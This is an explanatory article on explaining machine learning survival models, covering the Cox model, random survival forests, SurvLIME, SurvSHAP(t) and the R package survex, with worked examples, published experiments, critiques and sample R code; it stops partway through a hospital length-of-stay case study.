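# survex and SurvSHAP(t): explaining machine learning survival models

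## Predicting survival in medicine, and how such models were explained before 2022

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as death, relapse or the breakdown of a machine. A survival model takes what a doctor knows about a patient today and returns a curve showing the probability that the patient will still be free of the event after a month, a year or five years. Machine learning survival models are more flexible than classical ones but much harder to inspect. SurvSHAP(t) explains their predictions by splitting a predicted curve into a contribution from each feature of the patient (such as age, a blood value or a treatment) at each moment. The R package survex includes this method and several others. Both come from MI².AI, a research group in Warsaw led by the statistician Przemysław Biecek, and researchers in Bremen also worked on survex.

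### Censored patients and survival curves

Medical studies usually end before every patient has had the event being studied. Between 1974 and 1984, the Mayo Clinic ran a trial with 312 patients who had primary biliary cirrhosis, a chronic liver disease. *Comparison of the Cox proportional hazards model and Random Survival Forest algorithm* (Graf, Todd and Baksh, 2025) uses data from this trial, and only 40% of the patients in that data have a recorded event.

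Suppose one patient in such a trial joins at age 52 with raised blood bilirubin and dies 800 days later. Another joins on the same day and is still alive when the trial closes on day 1,800. We know only that her survival time is longer than 1,800 days, which statisticians call censoring. Dropping patients like her from the data would remove many of the longest survivors, and counting day 1,800 as her death would make the disease look deadlier than it is. A survival dataset therefore records each patient's features x, the observed time, and an indicator δ that equals 1 for an event and 0 for censoring.

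Write T for the time of the event. The survival function is S(t) = P(T > t), the probability that the event has not happened by time t. The hazard h(t) is the rate of the event at time t among those who have not yet had it. To get it, take the probability of an event in a short interval after t, given survival up to t, and divide by the length of the interval as that length shrinks to zero. Adding up the hazard from 0 to t gives the cumulative hazard H(t). Since the hazard is also the proportional rate at which the survival curve falls, h(t) = −d/dt ln S(t), integration gives

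S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

Some models return the survival function S(t) and others return the cumulative hazard H(t). The formula S(t) = exp(−H(t)) converts one into the other, so a cumulative hazard of 0.5 at five years means a five-year survival probability of exp(−0.5), or about 61%.

### The Cox model and the random survival forest

The most common survival model in medicine is still the one that David Cox published in 1972. It starts from a baseline hazard h₀(t), the same for everybody, and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the patient:

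h(t | x) = h₀(t) · exp(b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ).

Here exp(b₁) is the hazard ratio of the first feature, the factor by which the hazard changes when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. A hazard ratio of 2 means twice the rate of death at every moment. This squares the baseline survival probability at each point on the curve, so a five-year figure of 61% drops to 37%.

The estimated coefficients b maximize a product of fractions, one for each death. Each fraction is the factor exp(b·x) of the patient who died, divided by the sum of these factors over everyone still at risk at that time. The baseline hazard cancels out of the fractions. Censored patients count in the sums until they leave the study.

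Time appears only in h₀(t), so the ratio of any two patients' hazards stays constant over time. This is the proportional hazards assumption, and real data often violate it. Graf and colleagues tested it on the Mayo trial and on a trial of 474 prostate cancer patients, and rejected it in both (p = 0.0075 and p = 0.036).

A treatment that helps early and harms later badly violates the proportional hazards assumption. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2024) simulated 3,000 patients over five years with such a treatment, comparable to an effective but very invasive chemotherapy. Treated patients at first survive more often than untreated ones, then less often, so the two survival curves cross. A plain Cox model cannot produce crossing curves because it treats one curve as the other raised to a constant power. Raising numbers between 0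 and 1 to a power above 1 makes them all smaller, and a power below 1 makes them all larger, so one curve stays above the other. The fitted hazard ratio is a compromise between the early benefit and the later harm, and describes neither period. A statistician can add a changing effect to the model by hand, but must first suspect that the effect changes.

*Random survival forests* (Ishwaran, Kogalur and colleagues, 2008) introduced a model that does not make this assumption. A random survival forest consists of many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the patients. The sample is drawn with replacement and leaves out 37% of the patients on average. At each branching, the algorithm picks a few features at random and chooses the split that makes survival differ most between the two resulting groups. Splitting stops when the groups would otherwise contain too few deaths.

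The algorithm then calculates a cumulative hazard for each final group, or leaf. At each time when patients die, it adds the number of deaths divided by the number of patients still under observation. Suppose that, of ten patients in a leaf, one dies in month 3, one leaves the study in month 5 and one dies in month 8. The cumulative hazard after month 8 is 1/10 + 1/8 = 0.225. To predict for a new patient, the forest sends her down every tree and averages the cumulative hazards of the leaves where she lands. The curves don't share a baseline, so two patients' curves can cross. In the simulation by Langbein and colleagues, the forest's average curve for treated patients started above the one for untreated patients and dropped below it before three years.

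### Measuring accuracy

The Brier score and the integrated Brier score recur in this literature. The Brier score at time t is the average squared difference between the predicted survival probability and the actual outcome, coded as 1 for a patient still free of the event and 0 for one who has had it. The status of patients who left the study before t is unknown, so the score gives extra weight to comparable patients whose status is known. Lower scores are better, and predicting 50% for everybody yields 0.25. The integrated Brier score averages these values over time.

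The C-index measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. We know that the patient who died on day 800 died before the one who was still alive on day 1,800, so the pair counts, and the model gets a point if it predicted a worse outcome for the patient who died. If the other patient had left the study on day 500, we couldn't tell who died first, and the calculation would skip the pair. The C-index is the total number of points divided by the number of usable pairs. Tied predictions get half a point, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Halving every predicted probability would leave the C-index unchanged but could make the Brier score much worse.

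Ishwaran and colleagues compared their forest with Cox regression on eleven datasets by the C-index. With its better splitting rules, the forest had the lowest error in nearly all of them, and the Cox model got steadily worse as they added columns of pure noise to one dataset. Graf and colleagues found more mixed results in real and simulated trial data. The forest usually had the better C-index, but the Cox model's probabilities could be better calibrated, that is, closer to the observed frequencies. The Cox model often had the better integrated Brier score when hazards were not proportional, the opposite of what one would expect from the crossing curves. A model that can represent a changing effect may still estimate it poorly. Heavy censoring also hurt the forest more than it hurt the Cox model.

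Models with similar scores can also differ in a way that matters to patients. In the simulated treatment study, the Cox model and the forest had similar Brier scores, although only the forest had detected the late harm. To find this difference, one has to look at how each model uses the treatment feature.

### Why the Warsaw group wanted explanations

Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues (2022) motivated *SurvSHAP(t)* by arguing that many users still prefer common, well-established models, mostly the Cox model in survival analysis, even though they perform worse. They attributed this preference to the opacity of the alternatives, because in medicine it is crucial to know what affects a model's output. *SurvLIMEpy* (2023), a paper on a Python tool from the same field, also describes medical practitioners' adoption of machine learning as limited.

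Opacity is probably only part of the reason clinicians stay with the Cox model. Krzyziński and colleagues collected no data from clinicians about this, and Graf and colleagues note that the Cox model is also quick and easy to use and provides confidence intervals for its hazard ratios, on which clinical decisions generally rest. Their comparison also suggests that clinicians who stay with it don't always give up accuracy.

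Langbein and colleagues, including four of the Warsaw researchers, argued in 2024 that hazard ratios are harder to interpret than their users assume. They called the Cox model's supposed ease of interpretation "a fallacy of ease of applicability". A hazard at three years concerns only the patients still alive at three years. If a treatment works, it keeps alive frail patients who would have died without it, so by then the survivors in the treated group are frailer on average than those in the other group. The two groups are then no longer comparable, even in a randomised trial with perfectly proportional hazards. Leaving out a feature that influences survival also changes the hazard ratios, and the resulting model generally no longer has the Cox form. Langbein and colleagues also cite a proof that, unless a hazard ratio equals 1, interpreting it causally requires an untestable assumption.

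This weakens the contrast between a transparent Cox model and an opaque forest and gives a reason to apply explanation methods to both, though it does not make the forest easier to understand. Langbein and colleagues also raise a fairness concern: censoring is often more common among marginalised groups, which can lead a model to overestimate their survival, and a user who cannot inspect the model may never notice.

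### Explanations of a single number

General tools for inspecting models existed well before 2022, some of them from the same group. Biecek writes on the group's page, *The Team*, that he formed it in 2016. It spans the Warsaw University of Technology and the University of Warsaw. *DALEX* (Biecek, 2018) presented the group's best-known software, an R package of the same name, as a common interface to many explanation methods. The user wraps a model in an object that also holds validation data and a prediction function. Every explanation method calls this function on selected or altered data and needs no access to the model's inner structure, so the same code works for a linear regression and a neural network. The package is still in use, and its entry in R's central archive, *DALEX* (Biecek, Maksymiuk and Baniecki, 2026), lists survex among the packages that import it.

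The design requires only that the model return a numeric score. The same is true of the usual form of Shapley values, an idea from game theory that *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) turned into the popular method SHAP. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to a prediction over all possible orders of revealing the features.

Suppose a model predicts one-year survival of 70% on average and 40% for a particular patient. If her age is revealed first, averaging over the bilirubin values of other patients, the prediction falls from 70% to 60%, and adding her bilirubin lowers it to 40%. In the other order, bilirubin lowers it from 70% to 55%, and age from 55% to 40%. Age contributes −10 points in one order and −15 in the other, so its Shapley value is the average, −12.5. Bilirubin's is −17.5. The two values add up to −30, the full difference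 between the average and the patient's prediction, a property called local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up feature contributions, only the Shapley values have a certain set of desirable properties. Calculating them exactly takes a lot of computation, since even ten features have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so programs use samples or shortcuts.

To apply such a tool to a survival model, the user must first reduce the curve to a number, such as survival at one year or an overall risk score. Krzyziński and colleagues objected that this loses information. A patient whose risk is high in the first months after an operation and low afterwards may get the same risk score as one whose chances decline slowly for years, and a doctor cannot see from a single set of contributions when each feature matters. Spytek, Krzyziński and colleagues (2023) added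 in the *survex* paper that packages such as DALEX cannot handle censoring.

The Warsaw group made an early attempt at a remedy in 2018 with survxai, an R package with four methods for explaining survival models. Spytek and colleagues name it as an inspiration for survex, which covers more models and newer methods. The developers no longer maintain survxai, and a notice from MI2DataLab, the group's account on the code-sharing site GitHub, refers users to survex.

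### SurvLIME

Two years after survxai, Kovalev, Utkin and Kasimov (2020) of Peter the Great St. Petersburg Polytechnic University proposed *SurvLIME*, a method that takes the whole predicted function as its input. They started from LIME, a widely used method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour nearby. A linear model predicts a number, so they replaced it with a Cox model, which predicts a function and still has one coefficient per feature. For a given patient x, the algorithm runs as follows.

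1. Estimate a baseline cumulative hazard H₀(t) from the training data.
2. Generate artificial patients close to x. The experiments used 1,000 points within a distance of 0.5.
3. Ask the complex model for the cumulative hazard of each artificial patient.
4. Give each artificial patient xₖ a weight wₖ that falls with the distance from x.
5. Find the Cox coefficients b whose cumulative hazards come closest to those of the complex model, and read them as the explanation.

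Cumulative hazards are step functions, constant between one event time tⱼ and the next, so the comparison in the last step is a sum over intervals:

minimise over b: Σₖ wₖ Σⱼ vₖⱼ² · (ln Hⱼ(xₖ) − ln H₀ⱼ − b·xₖ)² · (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ).

The logarithm turns the Cox model's multiplication into addition, so the expression in brackets is linear in b. The whole problem is then convex, and standard software can solve it reliably. The factor vₖⱼ roughly corrects for the difference between a gap in the logarithms and a gap in the hazards themselves. A large coefficient marks an influential feature, but the features have different units, so a fair ranking first multiplies each coefficient by the patient's value for that feature.

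The explanation cannot change over time because the coefficients b in the formula do not depend on j, the index of the time intervals. One set of coefficients has to fit all intervals at once. If a treatment lowers the logarithm of the cumulative hazard by 0.5 in the first half of the period and raises it by 0.5 in the second, then with equal weights the best single coefficient is zero, and the treatment appears to do nothing. Kovalev and colleagues regarded this independence from time as an advantage because it makes the optimisation much simpler.

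The SurvLIME experiments did not test this. They used artificial patients generated from Cox models with five features, two of which mattered, and a second Cox model, trained on these data, as the black box. SurvLIME recovered the black box's coefficients closely. An explanation of this kind describes the model, including the model's mistakes. When the black box was trained on a mixture of two populations with different true coefficients, SurvLIME's output matched the black box (errors of 0.023 and 0.014) much better than it matched the process that had generated the data (0.089 and 0.065).

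A random survival forest has no true coefficients to compare with, so Kovalev and colleagues checked only whether the approximating curves lay close to the forest's, and found that they did. But when the forests were trained on 10 to 40 patients, the approximation's coefficients differed between training sets, which they attributed to changes in the forests themselves.

Langbein and colleagues found this evidence weak. Kovalev and colleagues simulated all their synthetic data from Cox models, so proportional hazards held by construction, and they did not compare SurvLIME with other explanation methods. They also gave no reason for their choice of neighbourhood and weights, which strongly affect the results of any LIME-type method. SurvLIME was also hard for other researchers to check, because Krzyziński and colleagues found no public code for it. They wrote their own version in 2022 and released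 it with SurvSHAP(t), which gives each feature a curve rather than the coefficient that SurvLIME gives.

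## SurvSHAP(t), 2022: explaining a predicted survival curve over time

Krzyziński and colleagues calculate Shapley values for the predicted survival probability separately at each time point, which gives a curve for each feature. A value of −0.10 at five years means the feature lowers the patient's predicted five-year survival by ten percentage points relative to the average prediction.

SurvSHAP, without the (t), is a different method by Alabdallah and colleagues. According to a 2024 review by Langbein and colleagues, it sorts patients into groups with similar predicted survival curves and then explains a second model that predicts the group.

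### A Shapley value at each moment

To calculate a Shapley value, the program must estimate what the model would predict from only some of a patient's features. It takes a set of background patients, such as the training data, and replaces their values for a set of features D with those of the patient under study. The model predicts a survival curve for each altered patient, and eₜ(D) is the average of these curves at time t. If D is empty, eₜ(∅) is the average prediction for the unaltered background patients, called the baseline. If D contains every feature, the altered patients are all copies of the patient under study, so eₜ(D) is that patient's predicted survival at time t.

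The contribution of feature d at time t is

φₜ(d) = (1/|Π|) · Σ_π [eₜ(before(π, d) ∪ {d}) − eₜ(before(π, d))].

Π is the set of all possible orders of the features, and before(π, d) contains the features that precede d in the order π.

Take an invented patient and a model with two features, treatment and heart function. Suppose that the program obtains these survival probabilities:

| Features known | Year 1 | Year 5 |
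|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Treatment only | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Heart function only | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.84 | 0.20 |

At year 1, revealing the treatment first raises the prediction from 0.80 to 0.90, a change of +0.10. Revealing it after heart function raises the prediction from 0.70 to 0.84, a change of +0.14. The treatment's contribution is the average of these two changes, +0.12. At year 5, the two changes are −0.05 and −0.15, so the contribution is −0.10. In this model, the treatment helps the patient at first and harms her later. Heart function contributes −0.08 at year 1 and −0.20 at year 5.

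Local accuracy holds separately at each time: 0.80 + 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.84, and 0.50 − 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.20. In general,

S(t | x) = eₜ(∅) + φₜ(1) + … + φₜ(p)

at every time t, where p is the number of features. The equation holds because the steps in any single order lead from the baseline to the patient's prediction, and averaging over orders doesn't change their total. It also holds if the program samples only a few orders, provided that it uses the same ones for every feature. Additivity therefore cannot show that the individual contributions are accurate.

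Krzyziński and colleagues carried over two other properties of SHAP. Missingness means that an absent feature contributes nothing. Consistency means that a feature's contribution cannot shrink if the model changes so that the feature's steps grow or stay the same.

Contributions to a survival probability vary over time even when the underlying effect is constant. Nobody has had the event at time zero, so every contribution starts at zero, and it shrinks again if all the predicted curves approach zero. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* that even a plain Cox model shows interactions between features on the survival scale. So a rising or falling contribution is weak evidence that the hazard ratio changes. Krzyziński and colleagues offer a normalised version, which divides each contribution by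 the sum of the absolute contributions at that time. The invented treatment's normalised value goes from +0.60 at year 1 to −0.33 at year 5.

### A faster estimate, and one number per feature

Eight features have 40,320 possible orders but only 256 subsets, and a regression on the subsets gives the same answer. Each subset becomes a row of ones and zeros in a matrix Z, with a one for every feature whose value the program reveals. A subset with s features gets the weight

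w = (p − 1) / [C(p, s) · s · (p − s)],

where C(p, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With eight features, a subset of one weighs 20 times as much as a subset of four. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, which forces the regression to reproduce the baseline and the patient's prediction exactly. The contributions are then

Φ = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀWY.

W contains the weights, and each row of Y is the average survival curve for one subset minus the baseline. Y and the contribution matrix Φ both have one column per time, so a single matrix calculation gives the contributions for the whole curve.

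For the invented patient at year 5, treatment alone changes the prediction by −0.05 and heart function alone by −0.15, a total of −0.20, but together they change it by −0.30. The regression divides the remaining −0.10, their joint effect, equally between them, which gives −0.10 for treatment and −0.20 for heart function, as before. A reader can't tell from these two values that a third of the drop comes from the combination. Krzyziński and colleagues acknowledge that the values can mislead when a model is not additive.

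To rank the features for one patient, they take the area between the contribution curve and zero:

ψ(d) = ∫ |φₜ(d)| dt, from 0 to the last event time.

If the invented patient's year 1 values apply throughout the first year and her year 5 values throughout the next four, the importance of treatment is 0.12 + 4 × 0.10 = 0.52, and that of heart function is 0.08 + 4 × 0.20 = 0.88. Without the absolute value, the treatment's early benefit would cancel part of its later harm. The integral weights every month equally, so a feature with a large effect for a few weeks after an operation can rank below one with a slight effect over many years. A user interested in the early period should read the curve instead of the ranking.

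### A simulated effect that changes sign

For their first experiment, Krzyziński and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases with the hazard

h(t | x) = h₀(t) · exp[(−0.9 + 0.1t + 0.9 ln t)x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.2x₃ + 0.1x₄ + 0.000001x₅].

The first feature lowers the hazard until about t = 2.1 and raises it afterwards. The next three have constant effects, and the fifth has almost no effect. A third of the cases were censored. The random survival forest had an integrated Brier score of 0.097, against 0.167 for the Cox model. Krzyziński and colleagues describe no separate test cases for this experiment, so overfitting may explain part of the forest's better score.

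In the example Krzyziński and colleagues plot, the first feature's contribution in the forest starts positive and turns negative. In the Cox model it doesn't, because that model cannot represent the change. SurvSHAP(t) thus showed a real difference between the two models. However, the forest also assigned part of the changing effect to other features, which the researchers expected from a model that isn't given the form of the effect.

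To test this over all cases, they counted how often a feature's contribution changed sign. A case counts if, between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the observed times, the contribution is positive for more than 5% of the period and negative for more than 5% of it.

| Feature | Forest | Cox model |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, changing effect | 0.954 | 0.000 |
| x₂, constant effect | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| x₃, constant effect | 0.154 | 0.072 |
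| x₄, constant effect | 0.274 | 0.066 |
| x₅, noise | 0.481 | 0.015 |

The measure picks out x₁ clearly, but in the forest the contributions of pure noise hover around zero and change sign in almost half of the cases. Because the measure does not account for their size, someone using it to search for time-dependent effects in real data could easily mistake noise for a moderate effect. Checking the size of the contributions as well would prevent this.

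Krzyziński and colleagues say that the small values for the Cox model should be zero, but a Cox model can produce real sign changes on the survival scale. Averaging over a feature gives slightly lower survival than inserting its mean while the cumulative hazard is low, and slightly higher survival once it is high. A patient with an average x₃ can therefore get a small positive contribution early and a small negative one later. This happens less easily with x₂, which takes only the values 0 and 1.

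The paper also checked the calculation itself. The additivity error was about 10⁻⁷, as expected for a method that satisfies local accuracy by construction. However, the printed formula for this error omits the baseline and compares the prediction with only the sum of the contributions. For the invented patient at year 5, it would compare 0.20 with −0.30 and count the baseline of 0.50 as error. The program presumably included the baseline, since the result would otherwise have been far from zero.

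Krzyziński and colleagues then recalculated the contributions with 10,000 background cases, and the new values correlated highly with the original ones. They call the larger calculation the ground truth, but it uses the same method, so the agreement shows that the results are stable, not that they are correct. The relative errors for x₁ were large in both models, and the researchers suspect that features whose effects change over time need more background cases.

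### The comparison with SurvLIME

The second experiment repeated Kovalev and colleagues' simulation set-up, with two datasets of 1,000 cases and two influential features in each. Krzyziński and colleagues held back a tenth of the cases for testing. They trained a Cox model on each dataset, ranked the features by the model's coefficients multiplied by the patient's feature values, and treated that ranking as the true one. The table shows each method's average agreement with that ranking, measured by a rank correlation that gives extra weight to the top places. A value of 1 means identical order.

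| Dataset | SurvLIME | SurvSHAP(t) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.763 | 0.917 |
| Second | 0.454 | 0.745 |

These conditions should have suited SurvLIME. The black box was a Cox model, which SurvLIME's surrogate can reproduce exactly, and the true ranking used the same product of coefficient and feature value as SurvLIME's ranking. That product depends on how far a patient's feature values are from zero, whereas SurvSHAP(t) compares the patient with the average patient. The features in the second dataset are not centred on zero, so the two rankings can differ there even if both methods work perfectly. SurvSHAP(t) still came closer to the true ranking. However, the Warsaw group wrote the SurvLIME code itself, and no feature had an effect that changed over time, so the comparison did not test the main advantage of SurvSHAP(t).

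A forest has no coefficients from which to derive a true ranking for each patient, so Krzyziński and colleagues used permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature's values among patients worsens the integrated Brier score. On the first dataset, SurvLIME's rankings for 100 test cases were close to random, while SurvSHAP(t) ranked the two influential features highest much more consistently. This is weaker evidence than the Cox comparison because permutation importance ranks features for the whole dataset, and a feature that matters little overall can still be decisive for one patient. A method that gave every patient the global ranking would look perfect in this test.

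### Heart failure patients in Faisalabad

The third experiment used the records of 299 heart failure patients from two hospitals in Faisalabad, Pakistan. Krzyziński and colleagues selected eight features and again trained a Cox model and a forest, which had integrated Brier scores of 0.152 and 0.093 respectively. For one patient, they show that ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps with each beat, lowers the forest's predicted survival more as time passes. For the same patient, some features, including platelet count, affect the two models' predictions differently.

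SurvSHAP(t) again did better than SurvLIME when the rankings were aggregated over patients. For the Cox model, SurvLIME most often ranked serum sodium first, although permutation importance placed it third from last. SurvSHAP(t) most often ranked age first, as permutation importance did. For the forest, SurvSHAP(t) ranked either ejection fraction or serum creatinine, a marker of kidney function, first 260 times. These two features also had the highest permutation importance, with almost equal scores (0.0456 and 0.0454).

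Krzyziński and colleagues write that such an analysis lets a physician decide which model's prediction is more adequate, but they did not test this with clinicians. The explanations show that the models treat platelets differently, but deciding which model is right takes medical knowledge or more data. A physician might also trust a wrong prediction more because its explanation looks plausible, and the experiment could not have detected that.

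### Computing time

Krzyziński and colleagues name computing time as a practical limitation. With eight features and all 299 patients as background, a full calculation for one patient requires 256 × 299, or about 76,500, predicted curves. Each additional feature doubles this number. The time points add less computation because the model returns a whole curve at once.

Sampling orders or subsets reduces the computation but introduces some error. Krzyziński and colleagues released a Python package, survshap, for models from the library scikit-survival. The user wraps a model and its data in an explainer object and requests explanations for one patient or a group. According to its page on PyPI, the public archive of Python packages, *survshap* has a fast option for tree-based models. The group also published the data, notebooks and results of their experiments so others can rerun them.

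Langbein, Koenen and Wright (2025), in *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models*, found SurvSHAP(t) inefficient for neural networks with many inputs and proposed GradSHAP(t), which uses the network's gradients and ran much faster in their tests. Their results also supported the accuracy of SurvSHAP(t). In a simulation with five features of increasing strength, both methods ranked the features over 300 test cases almost identically and in line with the process that generated the data, while SurvLIME did not. Langbein and Wright had already worked with the Warsaw group, so this is not a fully independent check.

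### Is the average patient a sensible baseline?

Every SurvSHAP(t) contribution depends on the baseline. Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues objected in *Explainable AI for survival analysis* (2022) that ordinary Shapley values compare a patient with an artificial person whose prediction equals the average. Survival times often have a long right tail, which pulls the average away from the typical patient. Their paper covers models that predict a single survival time and does not discuss SurvSHAP(t), but SurvSHAP(t) also uses an average as its baseline.

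Their alternative, median-SHAP, replaces the averages over background patients with medians. Each prediction is then compared with that of a real patient whose prediction is the median. In a dataset of 500 heart attack patients, that patient was a 59-year-old with congestive heart failure and a heart rate of 117.

To test the idea, Ter-Minassian and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a patient's predicted survival time was above the median, and compared its SHAP explanations with those of the original model. For age, the explanations differed by 1.87 with median-SHAP and 7.84 with ordinary SHAP. For congestive heart failure, median-SHAP did worse, with a difference of 1.03 against 0.54. The test also favours median-SHAP, because the classifier splits patients at the median.

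Langbein and colleagues, who include the developers of SurvSHAP(t), replied in their review that median-SHAP works only for models that predict a survival time, which are rare in practice, and that it loses local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Ter-Minassian and colleagues maintain that it preserves additivity, and the formula they printed does. Each step in the formula is the difference between two medians, so the steps in any order add up to the patient's prediction minus the median prediction. Additivity would fail if the formula took the median of the differences instead.

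A better reply is that the argument for using the median applies only to single numbers. One could take the median of the predicted curves at each time, but the patient in the middle at year 1 may not be in the middle at year 5, in which case the baseline curve would belong to no patient, just like the average. Users of SurvSHAP(t) can partly address the objection by choosing background patients who make a meaningful comparison, such as people with the same disease stage.

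### Outside comparisons

*SurvBeX* (Utkin, Eremenko and Konstantinov, 2023) reports the least favourable result for SurvSHAP(t). The paper comes from St. Petersburg, where SurvLIME also originated. It keeps SurvLIME's artificial neighbours but replaces the Cox model with the Beran estimator, which predicts a patient's survival curve from the most similar training patients. Its explanation is the set of weights that determine how much each feature counts towards similarity.

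They trained a forest on 400 simulated cases in two clusters, each with different Cox coefficients. The table shows the average share of feature pairs that each method ordered correctly, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | 5 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| SurvBeX | 0.956 | 0.825 |
| SurvLIME | 0.685 | 0.642 |
| SurvSHAP(t) | 0.581 | 0.583 |

SurvSHAP(t) did little better than guessing, but the right order came from the coefficients that generated the data, and the forest may well have used the features differently. The clusters don't overlap on any feature, so the forest could separate them using any one of the five, whatever its coefficient. Within a cluster, even the strongest feature changes the hazard by a factor of at most 1.2, which is hard to learn from 200 cases. A faithful explanation of such a forest could therefore score poorly. SurvBeX has an advantage in this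 test because its weights depend directly on the training data, as Utkin and colleagues point out, so it may recover effects that the forest missed. The experiment is a reason not to read SurvSHAP(t) as a description of the disease, but it doesn't show that the method misdescribes the model.

Two groups extended the approach in 2026 to patients with repeated measurements. SurvSHAP(t) shows at which point on the predicted curve a feature matters, but not whether last month's bilirubin value mattered more than last year's. *DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) also computes separate Shapley values for each prediction time, but treats every combination of feature and measurement time as a separate feature. Its simplest versions, which average over background patients much as SurvSHAP(t) does, came closer to the known contributions in simulated data than random values did. The margin was small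 for one neural network (a root mean squared error of 0.0064, against 0.0077 for random values) and larger for another (0.0135 against 0.0265).

Nguyen and Guilloux (2026), in *DynSurvX*, also describe SurvSHAP(t) as limited to features with a single value per patient. Their method first finds the influential features, then divides only the histories of those features into shorter intervals. This cut computing time by 41–80% compared with an existing method for time series. Neither group tested its method against SurvSHAP(t).

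## The survex package and its use on hospital and cancer data, 2022 to 2025

In 2022, the Warsaw group released survex, which lets R users apply SurvSHAP(t), SurvLIME and several older methods to almost any survival model with a few commands.

### One wrapper for every model

The many R packages for survival models return different kinds of curves, often evaluated at different time points. survex solves this problem the same way DALEX does. Its explain() function stores the model in a wrapper, together with patient data, the observed outcomes and functions that return predictions in a standard format. All other survex functions work on this wrapper.

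explain() recognises models from survival, ranger, randomForestSRC, censored and mlr3proba, which cover the most common survival models in R. For any other model, the user supplies a prediction function. It must take the model, a table of patients and a list of times, and return a table with one row per patient and one column per time.

The commands below train a random survival forest on a well-known dataset of lung cancer patients and then explain the model. Columns 3 and 4 hold each patient's survival time and status. Spytek, Krzyziński and colleagues (2023) caution in the package's manual, *Explainable Machine Learning in Survival Analysis*, that some functions break if these columns stay among the features.

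```
patients <- veteran[, -c(3, 4)]
outcome  <- Surv(veteran$time, veteran$status)

forest  <- ranger(Surv(time, status) ~ ., data = veteran)
wrapped <- explain(forest, data = patients, y = outcome)

model_performance(wrapped)
plot(model_parts(wrapped))
plot(model_profile(wrapped, variables = "karno"))
plot(predict_parts(wrapped, patients[1, ]))
```

Functions that start with "model" concern the whole model, and those that start with "predict" concern one patient.

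| Function | Question |
|---|---|
| model_performance | How accurate are the predictions, overall and at each time? |
| model_parts | Which features does this accuracy depend on? |
| model_profile | How does the average predicted curve change with a feature? |
| model_survshap | How strongly does each feature shift the predictions for a group of patients? |
| predict_parts | Which features raise or lower this patient's curve? |
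| predict_profile | What would the model predict if one feature of this patient were different? |

predict_parts uses SurvSHAP(t) by default, but the user can choose SurvLIME instead. In a 2022 introduction to the package, Spytek and colleagues applied model_parts to a forest trained on the lung cancer data. Until about day 100, the forest's accuracy depended most on the Karnofsky score, a rating of how well a patient copes with daily life. After that, the type of tumour cell mattered most.

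The commands above evaluate the forest on the patients it was trained on, so its accuracy will look better than it would on new patients. Users can avoid this by giving explain() a separate set of test patients. If they give it no data, explain() extracts the training data from the model where possible.

### Upkeep and limits

Spytek and colleagues published survex 1.2.0 in R's central archive on 24 October 2023, and it was still the current release in July 2026. The development version, *Explainable Machine Learning in Survival Analysis* (Spytek, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2024), last changed on 15 June 2024. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, listed eight open issues in August 2025. The package is still available for current versions of R, but its development seems to have stalled.

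In their 2023 paper, Spytek and colleagues wrote that survex handled only right-censored data with a single type of event, and that they intended to extend it. A patient's record is right-censored when the event, if it happens, comes after the last observation. A relapse that occurred at an unknown time between two check-ups does not fit this format. Neither do competing risks, where one event rules out another, as when a patient dies in hospital and cannot go home. The limit apparently still holds, since version 1.2.0 did not remove it and ModelOriented, the GitHub account that hosts the package, lists no planned features.

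If users record a competing event as censoring, survex will run, but the predicted curve will describe a hypothetical world in which that event does not happen.

### Explaining a whole model over time

In *Hospital Length of Stay Prediction Based on Multi-modal Data* (2023), Baniecki, Sobieski and colleagues applied survex to data from hospital patients. In 2025 they published a longer journal version, which formally defined the time-dependent explanations of a whole model and added a study of cancer data.

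Partial dependence is the average predicted curve when a feature takes the same value v for everyone:

PDₜ(v) = (1/n) · Σᵢ S(t | xᵢ with the feature set to v).

To estimate a treatment's effect, the program marks all n patients as treated and averages their predicted curves, then marks them all as untreated and averages again. The difference between the two averages at time t is the treatment's average effect on the model's predictions at that time.

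For permutation importance, Baniecki and colleagues use the Brier score at each time instead of the integrated score:

PIₜ(G) = BSₜ(after shuffling G) − BSₜ(before).

BSₜ is the Brier score at time t, and G is one feature or a group of features. If shuffling G raises the score at one year from 0.12 to 0.15, the importance of G at that time is 0.03. A negative value means the model predicted better with the shuffled values, which can happen when it has learned noise.

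Shuffling features as a group is useful when they carry the same information. If two genes are always active together, a model can rely on one when the other is shuffled, so both look unimportant when shuffled separately. Shuffling them together shows how much the model depends on the pair. However, a large group has more chances to matter than a small one, so a high score for a large group does not mean that its features are individually informative.

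Global SurvSHAP(t) averages the size of a feature's contributions over patients:

Iₜ(d) = (1/n) · Σᵢ |φₜ(d, xᵢ)|.

Taking the absolute value keeps opposite effects in different patients from cancelling out. Unlike permutation importance, global SurvSHAP(t) does not use the observed outcomes, so it measures how much a feature changes the predictions, not whether it makes them more accurate. A noise feature that a model has overfitted to can therefore have a high global SurvSHAP(t) value but zero or negative permutation importance on new patients.

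### Length of stay and visible medical devices

Baniecki and colleagues studied how well a chest X-ray predicts when a patient will leave hospital. The event is discharge, so the survival function S(t) gives the probability that the patient is still in hospital t days after the X-ray. A high curve means a long predicted stay.

The dataset covers 1,235 patients from one Polish hospital. Half stayed no longer than seven days after the X-ray, but the longest stay was 330 days. Two radiologists converted the written X-ray reports into 17 yes-or-no features, such as fluid around the lungs or visible medical devices. Software calculated another 76 features from the images.

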